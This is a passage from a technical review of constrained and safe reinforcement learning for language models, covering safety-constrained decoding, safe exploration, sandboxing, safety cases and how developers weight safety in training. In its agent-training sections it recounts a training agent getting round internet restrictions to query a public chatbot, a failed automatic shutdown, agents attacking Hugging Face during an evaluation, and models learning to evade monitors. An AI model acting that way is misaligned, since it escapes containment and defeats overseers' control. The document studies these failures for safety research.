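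Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, found a similar problem in a matched experiment that used 251,334 human moral judgements to train models in two ways. Standard training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements on familiar prompts but made them more vulnerable across a range of adversarial tests. Training their internal representations to group situations as people do produced safety that carried over to adversarial prompts. The experiment had no cost limit, so it is only indirect evidence about constrained training.

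### Later fine-tuning

A certificate applies only to the policy that passed the test. If someone fine-tunes the model afterwards, the certificate doesn't cover the new policy, even if the prompt distribution stays the same.

A small change to the model can matter when the certified harm rate is low. Suppose the original model's harm rate is 0.1 per cent on every prompt. A fine-tuned model with a KL divergence of only 0.02 from it could have a harm rate of about 1.2 per cent, if all of the change went towards harmful responses. A divergence of 2.8 could make half of the responses harmful. These are worst cases, but they show that staying close to a safe model doesn't guarantee that a strict limit will still hold.

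In the experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning on partly harmful data made Qwen-3.5-4B much less safe. Their constraint prevented most of this damage, but it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning applies it, and someone who downloads a model's weights can leave it out. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can at least repeat the safety test after each change.

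### Long conversations

Safe RLHF trained and tested models on single questions, and HC-RLHF keeps the same single-step formulation. In a conversation, the prompt at the tenth turn includes the model's nine earlier answers and the user's replies to them. Training that changes the policy therefore also changes the distribution of later prompts, even if users behave exactly as before, and a fixed set of opening questions doesn't reflect that change.

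Testing also requires more data, because turns in the same conversation are not independent. A test of 150 conversations with 20 turns each has 3,000 turns but only 150 independent samples. If no conversation contains a harmful response, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of conversations that would is about 2 per cent. The simulated users in the test must also respond to the model as real users would, including those who persist after a refusal.

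Robust training is harder here too, because the user's replies now act as transitions between states, and nobody knows their probabilities exactly. The convexity argument for uncertain prompts no longer applies, so there can again be a duality gap.

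## Can the constraint be enforced while the model is answering?

A constraint can be applied during decoding, when the model chooses its response token by token. It can then act on the response a user is about to see instead of on an average over prompts, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that retraining is expensive and that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, group of users or change in the safety requirements. Constraining decoding avoids retraining but requires extra computation for every answer.

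### A safety budget for each response

Ji and colleagues aim to keep every response within its limit with probability one. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget d and keeps track of what remains. After a token with safety cost c, the remaining budget z changes according to

z ← (z − c) / γ, starting from z = d.

With γ = 1, the method subtracts each cost from the budget. If the budget is 10 and the first two sentences have costs of 4 and 3, then 3 remains, and a third sentence with a cost of 5 would exceed it.

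Adding the remaining safety budget, z, to the state (state augmentation) turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that needs no multiplier. The task cost (the negative reward) is unchanged while z is above 0 and becomes infinite once z reaches 0. Adding z can give a robot information that its state lacks, but it is only a convenience for a chatbot, because z can be computed from the text already in the chatbot's state.

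The main theorem is that if the best policy for this new problem has finite expected cost, it keeps every response within the budget with probability one. This is because an over-budget response has infinite cost, so a policy with any positive probability of producing one would have infinite expected cost.

The result requires non-negative safety costs, so that the remaining budget never increases. It also requires that some policy always stays within the budget, which a model can usually do by refusing. A second theorem shows that the method can use the model's internal states instead of the text if those states determine the costs and the next state.

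The theorem guarantees less for a chatbot than it seems to. A chatbot's transitions only append tokens, and the problem has no KL penalty, so an optimal policy can write the best response that fits the budget. Even a finite penalty rules out responses that exceed the budget if it is larger than any possible task cost. The theorem doesn't cover the hard part, which is finding a good response within the budget.

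### The search and its critic

InferenceGuard samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified model, keeps the best quarter and extends those. If none is acceptable, it samples again and avoids repeating tokens at the positions where they failed.

A cost model may be able to score only finished responses, so Ji and colleagues also trained a critic network with 0.7 billion parameters. It uses the language model's internal states to predict whether a response will finish within the budget and what its task cost will be. They trained the critic on five responses per training prompt, sampled from the base model.

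The critic weakens the guarantee in two ways. A continuation passes if the critic gives it more than a 50 per cent chance of finishing within the budget, so even a perfectly calibrated critic would accept one with a 49 per cent chance of exceeding the budget. The critic also learned from the base model's ordinary completions, which may differ from those that the search selects.

The cost model still checks the finished candidates, so a critic's error leads to an over-budget answer only if every surviving candidate is over budget. If that is still the case after the last retry, the published algorithm returns one of them anyway. Returning a fixed refusal instead would prevent over-budget answers, at least by the cost model's standard.

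The search can fail even with a perfect critic. If 1 per cent of a model's responses to a prompt are safe, 128 independent samples will contain no safe response 28 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10. "Best of 500" means sampling 500 complete responses and returning the one with the best score.

| Starting model | Decoding | Within budget | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
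|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Ordinary sampling | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| | Best of 500, fixed multiplier of 5 | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 |
| | Best of 500, safety budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| | Beam search, 128 candidates, safety budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | Ordinary sampling | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
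| | Best of 200, safety budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| | InferenceGuard without critic | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

On Alpaca-7B, 9 per cent of the answers still exceeded the budget, so the practical method does not achieve almost-sure safety. The critic raised the share of answers within the budget by only 3 percentage points. Retrying after failed continuations seems to matter much more, since InferenceGuard without a critic had a share 29 points higher than beam search with the same budget and number of candidates.

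The two best-of-500 rows show safety compensation again. The fixed multiplier produced a lower average cost than the budget (−1.27 versus 0.42), but fewer of its responses stayed within the limit. Ji and colleagues set this multiplier by hand, so a calibrated one might have done better.

The perfect score on Beaver-v3 depends on the cost model that also guided the search, so it doesn't show that people would find every answer safe. InferenceGuard's reported average costs are also negative, so the raw scores don't meet the theorem's first condition. A negative cost adds to the remaining budget, which means harmless text could offset harmful text within one answer. RePO's rectified cost would prevent this. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

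### LARA: a multiplier for re-ranking

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues keep the multiplier, λ, but use it only to choose between responses. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), starts from the same dual function that Huang and colleagues minimised before training. It estimates λ from 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds it quickly. To allow for differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, the researchers resampled the calibration data 10,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers, which took about two minutes.

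For each new prompt, the unmodified model then writes 20 responses, and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λC. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the calibrated multiplier gives the solution to the expected-cost problem when a method samples whole responses. They claim only a heuristic for methods that adjust each token's probability, because the exact adjustment would require averaging over every possible continuation.

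The claim about whole responses is also too strong for best-of-20 selection. The closed-form policy chooses each response with a probability that depends on its score, while best-of-20 always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and β = 1, an average cost limit of 0.3 gives λ = 0.19. The harmful response then scores 0.81 and the refusal 0.19. The closed-form policy chooses the harmful response 65 per cent of the time, as intended, but best-of-20 returns it unless all 20 samples are refusals. The average cost under best-of-20 is therefore almost 1, far above the limit. Choosing randomly among the 20 samples, with probabilities proportional to exp((R − λC)/β), would come much closer to the intended policy.

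In the experiments, best-of-20 did much better than this example suggests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was 0.02 to 0.14 below the limit at five limits from −3.5 to −4.5. Calibrating on 20 responses per prompt and then choosing among 20 probably helped, because when β is small the dual function, like best-of-20, depends mostly on the highest-scoring response in each group. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 raised λ from 1.7 to 17.4, and no value of λ could meet a limit of −5, because re-ranking can only select responses that the base model produces.

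LARA's cost models, like HC-RLHF's, were trained only on comparisons, so meeting a limit doesn't establish any particular harm rate. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B because the untreated Qwen model had a higher average cost.

Another theorem bounds the error in the estimated multiplier, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers multipliers from 0 to 1, the theorem applies only with more than nine million responses per calibration prompt. The evidence for using 20 responses per prompt comes from the experiments.

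In tests on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with Llama, LARA's best-of-20 answers had the best trade-off among the decoding methods when scored by separate reward and cost models, though Safe RLHF did better overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, raising λ from 0 to its calibrated value, or to a much larger one, made little difference.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That may be part of the explanation. But GPT-4o-mini's judgments showed steady gains in harmlessness as λ rose in one token-level method, so they can reflect the effect of a multiplier. Best-of-20 may have improved the cost scores more than it improved the answers.

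### SITAlign: thresholds at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on satisficing, the psychological idea that people pursue one main goal and accept any result that is good enough on the others. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward subject to minimum values for the others. At each step it considers ten candidate tokens, samples completions for each and scores them. It then estimates new multipliers with a quadratic approximation around zero and uses them to adjust the tokens' probabilities.

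The constraint applies to the average over possible next tokens given the current text, so an easy prompt cannot offset a dangerous one. The approximation is likely to be least accurate when the constraint needs a large multiplier. The theorems bound the loss in the Lagrangian, which combines reward and constraints, but they do not guarantee that each threshold is met.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 compared the helpfulness of answers with a baseline's. It judged SITAlign's answers at least as helpful 22.3 per cent more often than those from multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted combination of rewards. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, but SITAlign met its threshold, a harmlessness score of −12. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged just over 90 per cent of responses at or above this score harmless, so a response can meet the threshold and still be harmful.

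### A safe region inside the model

Chen and colleagues place the constraint on the model's internal activations, the numbers that a layer passes to the next one. Their method, SaP, learns a safety polytope, a region with flat faces called facets. A small network first converts the activations h into features f(h). The state counts as safe if every facet k satisfies

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ,

where training determines the direction φₖ and the threshold ξₖ. The training data are texts labelled safe or unsafe. The loss pushes safe examples inside every facet and each unsafe example outside at least one.

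Before choosing each token, the method checks whether the activations are inside the polytope. If they are, it changes nothing. If they are outside, it uses a few steps of a Lagrangian method to search for the smallest change that brings them back inside, and the model continues from the altered activations.

The idea comes from a result about CMDPs that any mixture of policies known to be safe is also safe. A region built only from such mixtures never includes an unsafe policy. But computing the region exactly is too slow for a language model's thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues trained a classifier instead. The classifier can put unsafe states inside the region. The original result also concerns a policy's average features rather than the activations at a single token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory.

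SaP was tested on nine kinds of attack. The training data came from the three most effective attacks on each model, not counting one kept only for evaluation.

| Model | Attack success without SaP | Attack success with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Steering barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But when the researchers used the same polytope to reject requests outright, Ministral's score fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, which suggests that the polytope flagged many harmless questions. A conventional neural classifier distinguished safe from unsafe text more accurately than the polytope on all three models, but it worked less well for steering.

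The facets also specialised somewhat without category labels. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to sexual content, which could help a developer see why the method intervened.

Under many attacks, SaP made the output incoherent, especially with Ministral-8B. An incoherent answer counts as a successful defence, so low attack success does not mean that the answers were useful. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal the incoherence.

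### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the limit covers | Extra work per answer | Learned safety signal | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard | Each response | 39 to 71 seconds instead of about 1 | Cost model, with an optional critic | Higher reward than ordinary sampling |
| LARA with best-of-20 | Average over prompts | 20 responses, each with a reward and a cost score | Cost model | Worse trade-off than Safe RLHF |
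| SITAlign | Average over next tokens | Completions for ten candidates at every token | Reward model for each threshold | More helpful than multi-objective decoding |
| SaP | Activations at each token | A check at every token and optimisation when it fails | Classifier on activations | MMLU unchanged, some incoherent answers |

The table's figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. SITAlign's search could require the most computation. For a 100-token answer, generating one full completion for each of ten candidates at every step would take about 50,000 extra tokens. SaP needs no additional responses, so it probably requires the least computation for long answers.

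Training takes a lot of computing up front but adds none to each later answer. InferenceGuard's extra 70 seconds per answer on Alpaca would add up to about 19,000 hours of computing over a million answers produced one at a time. An operator under pressure to cut costs could reduce the number of candidates, which would make the search less likely to find a safe answer.

All four methods depend on a learned safety signal. A search over hundreds of candidates can find responses that exploit the signal's errors, much as training does. A developer can replace a faulty cost model without retraining the language model, but would then have to recalibrate LARA's multiplier or retrain InferenceGuard's critic.

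These safeguards also work only while the operator keeps them in place. A company that serves a model from its own computers controls the decoding code, so users cannot simply turn the constraint off. Anyone who has the weights can switch to ordinary sampling and recover the original model exactly. Removing safety training, by contrast, usually requires further fine-tuning, which takes data and computation.

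The starting model therefore still matters. Without InferenceGuard, Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget on 29.5 per cent of prompts and Beaver-v3 on 75.9 per cent. Combining constrained training with constrained decoding would leave some protection if someone disabled the search.

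## Can a model be kept safe while it is still learning?

Constrained training and constrained decoding both concern the answers that users receive after training. Neither stops a model from doing harm while it is still learning. A Lagrangian method even relies on violations to raise its multiplier. Research on safe exploration tries to keep violations rare or absent during training. Much of it deals with robots and other physical systems, where a mistake can break the machine or injure someone before training ends.

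A learner needs some prior knowledge to avoid a harmful action without ever trying it. The classical methods differ mainly in the kind of knowledge they assume.

### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that physical systems rarely meet this assumption. A crashed helicopter can't fly home, and a skier at the bottom of a valley with no lift is stuck there. They therefore call an exploration policy safe if the agent keeps a way back. Suppose the agent starts in a home state and someone recalls it at a random time T. There must be a return policy such that

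P( the agent gets home after a recall at time T ) ≥ p,

where the designer chooses p. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of forbidden states, though simpler, isn't enough. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe with probability 0.8 and the other always ends up in a state it can never leave. Whether the shared action and state are safe therefore depends on the policy.

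In another example, the agent has two equally likely maps of its environment, and the way back is in a different direction on each. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which direction to take, so the definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the possible maps.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that can be checked efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for getting home, with a penalty for every uncertain transition. It then solves an ordinary CMDP that rewards exploration and requires the penalised chance of getting home to be at least p. Suppose an action leads home on one of two equally likely maps and to a dead end on the other. The true chance of getting home is 0.5, but the penalty is also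 0.5, so the penalised chance is zero. Once observations show which map is right, the penalty disappears.

The algorithm can miss some safe ways to explore, but in tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than ordinary methods, which ignore whether the agent can get back.

### Growing a safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent starts with a few states and actions known to be safe. They also assume that the safety measure is regular, which roughly means that similar states are similarly safe. The agent takes measurements inside the safe set and uses them to work out which neighbouring states must also be safe. It then moves into those states and repeats the process. SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm for tuning a machine's settings, expands its set of permitted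 settings in much the same way.

For example, suppose the cost can change by at most 0.1 per metre and the limit is 0.5. If the agent measures a cost of 0.3, every point within two metres is safe. If the cost could jump without warning, the agent could not use that measurement to tell whether its next step was safe. Moldovan and Abbeel rely on a similar assumption because their agent must learn about some actions before trying them.

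*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) defines safety as stability, meaning the controller brings the system back towards its resting point. The method uses a statistical model of the dynamics to certify stability while improving the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards algorithms for real-world problems.

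### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks the learner's actions and prevents any that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the arm never moves while the door is open". An algorithm then builds the shield from the rules and a simplified model of the environment.

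The shield works the same way however complicated the learner is, because it depends only on what the learner observes and does. In Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, agents with a shield performed at least as well as agents without one, and usually learned better. The researchers say the main drawback is that the shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

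Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the average cost after every update but does not rule out individual actions. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that the constraints are nearly satisfied at each iteration, including for neural networks.

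In each round, CPO runs the current policy π_k and measures its cost C(π_k). It also estimates the cost advantage A_C(s,a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. The new policy π is the one that most improves the reward subject to

C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ,

where δ limits the size of the update. The average in the first condition uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, because nobody has run the new policy yet. If the new policy reaches different states, the predicted cost can be wrong.

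Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies. Here ε is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. A KL divergence of δ allows a distance of at most √(δ/2), which gives

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

The error doesn't build up across updates, because CPO measures the actual cost again each time. But the bound is very loose for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 140, even though the discounted total cost can't exceed 100 when each cost is between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would make training extremely slow.

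For a language model that answers single questions, treating the whole response as one action again removes the difficulty, because this is equivalent to setting γ to 0, which makes the extra term vanish. An exact CPO update would then never exceed the limit. The remaining error comes from estimating the cost on a finite batch and solving the update only approximately.

The practical version of CPO approximates the update, so it can exceed the cost limit. When no permitted update would bring the policy back within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that round and only reduces the cost. It also adds a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the agent is about to enter an unsafe state.

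The experiments with CPO used simulated robots that were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone, or were rewarded for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all of these tasks. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often violated it during training. When this method trained a four-legged robot, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

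Later evidence was less favourable to CPO. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and measured the costs that agents accumulated throughout training. CPO exceeded its cost limits on most tasks, while simpler Lagrangian methods stayed closer to theirs. So a guarantee for the exact update doesn't necessarily make the approximate version safer.

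CPO also limits only an average, so it permits some accidents during training whenever the limit is above zero.

| Approach | Knowledge needed in advance | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a way back | A home state and probabilities for the possible dynamics | The chance of getting home |
| Growing a safe region | Some safe states, and a safety measure that changes gradually | The states and actions the agent tries |
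| Shield | Formal rules and a model of which actions break them | Every action, if the model is right |
| CPO | A starting policy within the limit | Average cost after each update, plus an error term |

### Does the problem arise for language models?

Safe exploration prevents little harm when the text a model produces in training goes only to a scorer. In Safe RLHF, harmful responses sampled during policy optimisation went to the reward and cost models, not to users. Annotators read some harmful samples, but a developer can manage that risk without changing the algorithm. Harmful samples are also useful, because policy-gradient training makes bad responses less likely by sampling and penalising them. The developer can therefore test only the final policy.

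Training a model to act as an agent is different because a computer carries out the model's commands. In its account of a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI says it uses sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, for some training and evaluation tasks. The sandboxes carry out actions such as editing a presentation and restrict the code a model can run. Any effect an action has outside the sandbox happens before anyone computes a cost.

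In an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent had to find information about a particular person using a stored copy of the web, with no live internet. It nevertheless reached a public chatbot service and sent it questions, most of which contained clues from the task. OpenAI said the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The penalty could make the agent less likely to do the same again, but it couldn't retract the questions already sent.

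Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. A Lagrangian method would have recorded the episode as another constraint violation and continued training.

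In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The reasons were evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack happened during an evaluation, so it is evidence about containment but not about exploration during learning.

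InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training new models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incident. The delay had nothing to do with exploration, because a model in pre-training learns to predict text and takes no actions.

### The classical assumptions in agent training

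A safe starting policy is easy to find but hard to improve safely. A model that never uses its tools can't do harm with them, but it also learns nothing about using them. A developer could instead start from a model that has passed safety tests, but training gives it abilities that those tests didn't cover. For example, a language model that can't find weaknesses in a network when training starts may be able to by the end. The four-legged robot shows the same danger on a small scale, since its starting policy was safe only because the robot couldn't yet run.

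CPO and Lagrangian methods also need to measure the cost before they can respond to it. The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour even if everything works. Monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as running the models being monitored. As with a learned cost model, training can't correct for violations that the monitor misses.

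Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot on a slope but not for commands on a computer. One extra character can change which folder a command deletes, so knowing that one command is harmless provides little evidence about another that looks almost the same. A developer could try to measure similarity by the effects of commands instead of their wording, but this requires a model of what each command does.

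A shield needs such a model too, although a rough one may be enough. A rule that blocks all connections to the live internet works much like a shield. It requires a complete description of how connections can leave the system, but no prediction of what the agent will do. OpenAI's description was incomplete in September. A proof that the shield enforces its rule would not have revealed the gap, because it would cover only the connections in the model.

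Whether actions are reversible depends on where they take effect. Inside a sandbox, the developer can undo any action by deleting the virtual computer and starting a new one from a saved copy. Outside it, nobody can reliably withdraw a message that someone has read or recover data that strangers have copied. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, the chance of getting home may fall from 1 to 0 in a single step.

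### Isolation as the safe set

Isolation makes the sandbox a known safe set. As long as nothing gets out, the developer doesn't need a safe starting policy, a smooth cost or a small update. The agent can try any action, and every policy that training passes through is safe for the outside world. OpenAI gives much the same reason in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It relies heavily on sandboxing during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

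In the theorems, the safe set is a property of the environment, but a sandbox is software that may have flaws. A more capable agent is more likely to find those flaws, whereas a steep slope doesn't become more dangerous as a robot learns. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, so that staff can find gaps before a model does during training.

Several independent barriers are safer than one. After the September incident, OpenAI added controls at two layers, either of which would have blocked the agent's access. If two independent barriers each fail on one attempt in 100, both fail on one attempt in 10,000, but an agent that keeps trying will probably get through eventually. Real barriers may also share a weakness that makes them fail together.

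Constrained training is still useful inside the sandbox. A blocked attempt to leave does no harm, and the developer can count such attempts and limit the share of episodes that contain one. This limit is an ordinary constraint on an expected value, so all the methods for average limits apply. Training could make attempts rarer while the barriers block the rest.

The agent may instead learn to avoid detection, just as a chatbot can learn to produce harmful responses that its cost model misses. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs aim to prevent one form of this. They recommend penalising models that exploit their training environments, but hiding the models' step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, hiding the reasoning is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read it.

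Isolation also limits what the agent can learn. A stored copy of the web doesn't change or respond to the agent's actions, so a model trained on it can't learn how live services behave. If the developer later connects the model to the internet, the distribution of states changes, and the harm rate measured in training may no longer apply.

### Safety cases for training runs

No theorem covers a combination of sandboxes, monitors and staff on call, so developers have to argue for its safety in another way. They can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and define them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes development, and therefore training.

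In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared eight days after the September incident. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

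The safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second held, detection alone didn't stop the run. The safety case also needed evidence that an alert would lead to a shutdown within a stated time. The new guidelines address this weakness by recommending that a run pause automatically before it does harm. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the trigger is a priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time. But in September a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued, so that trigger alone would not have been enough.

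Under the guidelines, a member of another team also looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone discovers a weakness that could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI plans to pause every run that depends on that case.

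These rules let a single reviewer stop a run, but the reviewers work for the company that pays for the delay. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. Without such standards, a developer that pauses may fall behind one that accepts more risk.

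## Do large developers train with explicit constraints?

Large developers disclose much less about what a model optimises during training than about the safety cases and pauses that determine whether a training run goes ahead. When a company publishes its reward formula, outsiders can check it for a constraint. Otherwise they can't rule one out, because a Lagrange multiplier used in training leaves no visible trace in the finished model.

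In 2025, Anthropic and Google published safety reports with their new models that named methods such as RLHF but gave no formula for the safety objective. The technical reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 described several kinds of reward, but not how much a safety violation counts against helpfulness. These reports therefore don't show whether the four companies train with explicit constraints. DeepSeek and Mistral were more specific about their reasoning models, R1 and Magistral. DeepSeek added its rewards together, and Mistral awarded fixed numbers of points for correct formatting, a correct answer and replying in the user's language. Both are ordinary weighted sums, so it is fair to say that neither company used explicit constraints in the training stages its report covers.

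### Llama 2's switching rule

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 in 2023 with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During PPO, each response got only one of the two scores:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, otherwise.

Meta then rescaled the scores and subtracted a KL penalty with a fixed β of 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size.

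The threshold of 0.15 only determines which model scores a response, so it is not a per-response limit, although it resembles one. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05, so training favours the less safe response. The threshold also caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set. Training maximised the average score and set no limit on how often unsafe responses could occur.

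### Constrained Generative Policy Optimization

A later method from Meta does start from a constrained problem. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, object that a weighted sum applies the same weights to every prompt. A mix of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), aims to

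maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to P( y passes every check ) = 1 and KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ KL_max.

The first constraint applies to every response, so it is as strict as the one behind RePO. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Sort the prompts into tasks. The experiment had five: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and coding, engaging the user, and harmful requests. Each task has its own reward model, checks and KL limit.
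2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Run the checks, which Xu and colleagues call judges. A response that fails any of them counts as a violation.
4. Compute an update for each task that favours compliant responses with high rewards.
5. Add the updates together, using a preset weight for each task.

Some judges are programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run code through unit tests, or check whether a response follows instructions such as "answer the question in two paragraphs". Others are language models that look for false claims, unsafe content and refusals of harmless requests.

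Xu and colleagues tested three ways of doing step 4. The main one, CRPG, first compares each response with a baseline response ȳ to the same prompt:

R_calib = σ( R(x,y) − R(x,ȳ) ).

By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new response. A response that fails a judge gets 0 instead. CRPG then multiplies the score by

max( 1 − ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) / KL_max, 0 ),

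so the score shrinks as the model makes a response more likely than the reference model did. The other two versions choose training examples instead. CODPO pairs the best compliant response with the worst violating one and trains on the pair with a form of DPO. CRRAFT discards all violations and fine-tunes the model on the best remaining response.

CGPO needs no multiplier because a violation never scores more than a compliant response. If the model could choose freely for each prompt, and every prompt had at least one response that passed every check and scored above zero, the best policy would never violate a constraint. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG's violation rate falls towards zero under assumptions they call mild.

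The argument is weaker for a network that can't treat every prompt separately. Suppose one set of weights violates a constraint 5 per cent of the time and its compliant responses score 0.9 on average, while another never violates one and averages 0.8. Training favours the first set, which averages 0.855 overall, because a violation loses only the reward that the response would otherwise have earned. CRPG has no λ that could increase this penalty.

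The researchers started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0, which is ten times the size of the models in most of the academic experiments. PPO and the CGPO versions ran for 600 steps. In the table, "false refusals" are refusals of harmless questions such as "How to kill the lights". The programming column gives the share of short Python problems from the MBPP set that the model solved without worked examples in the prompt.

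| Training | Safety violations | False refusals | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3% | 18% | 50% |
| DPO | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 0.2% |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5% | 4% | 63% |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2% | 12% | 57% |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1% | 24% | 51% |

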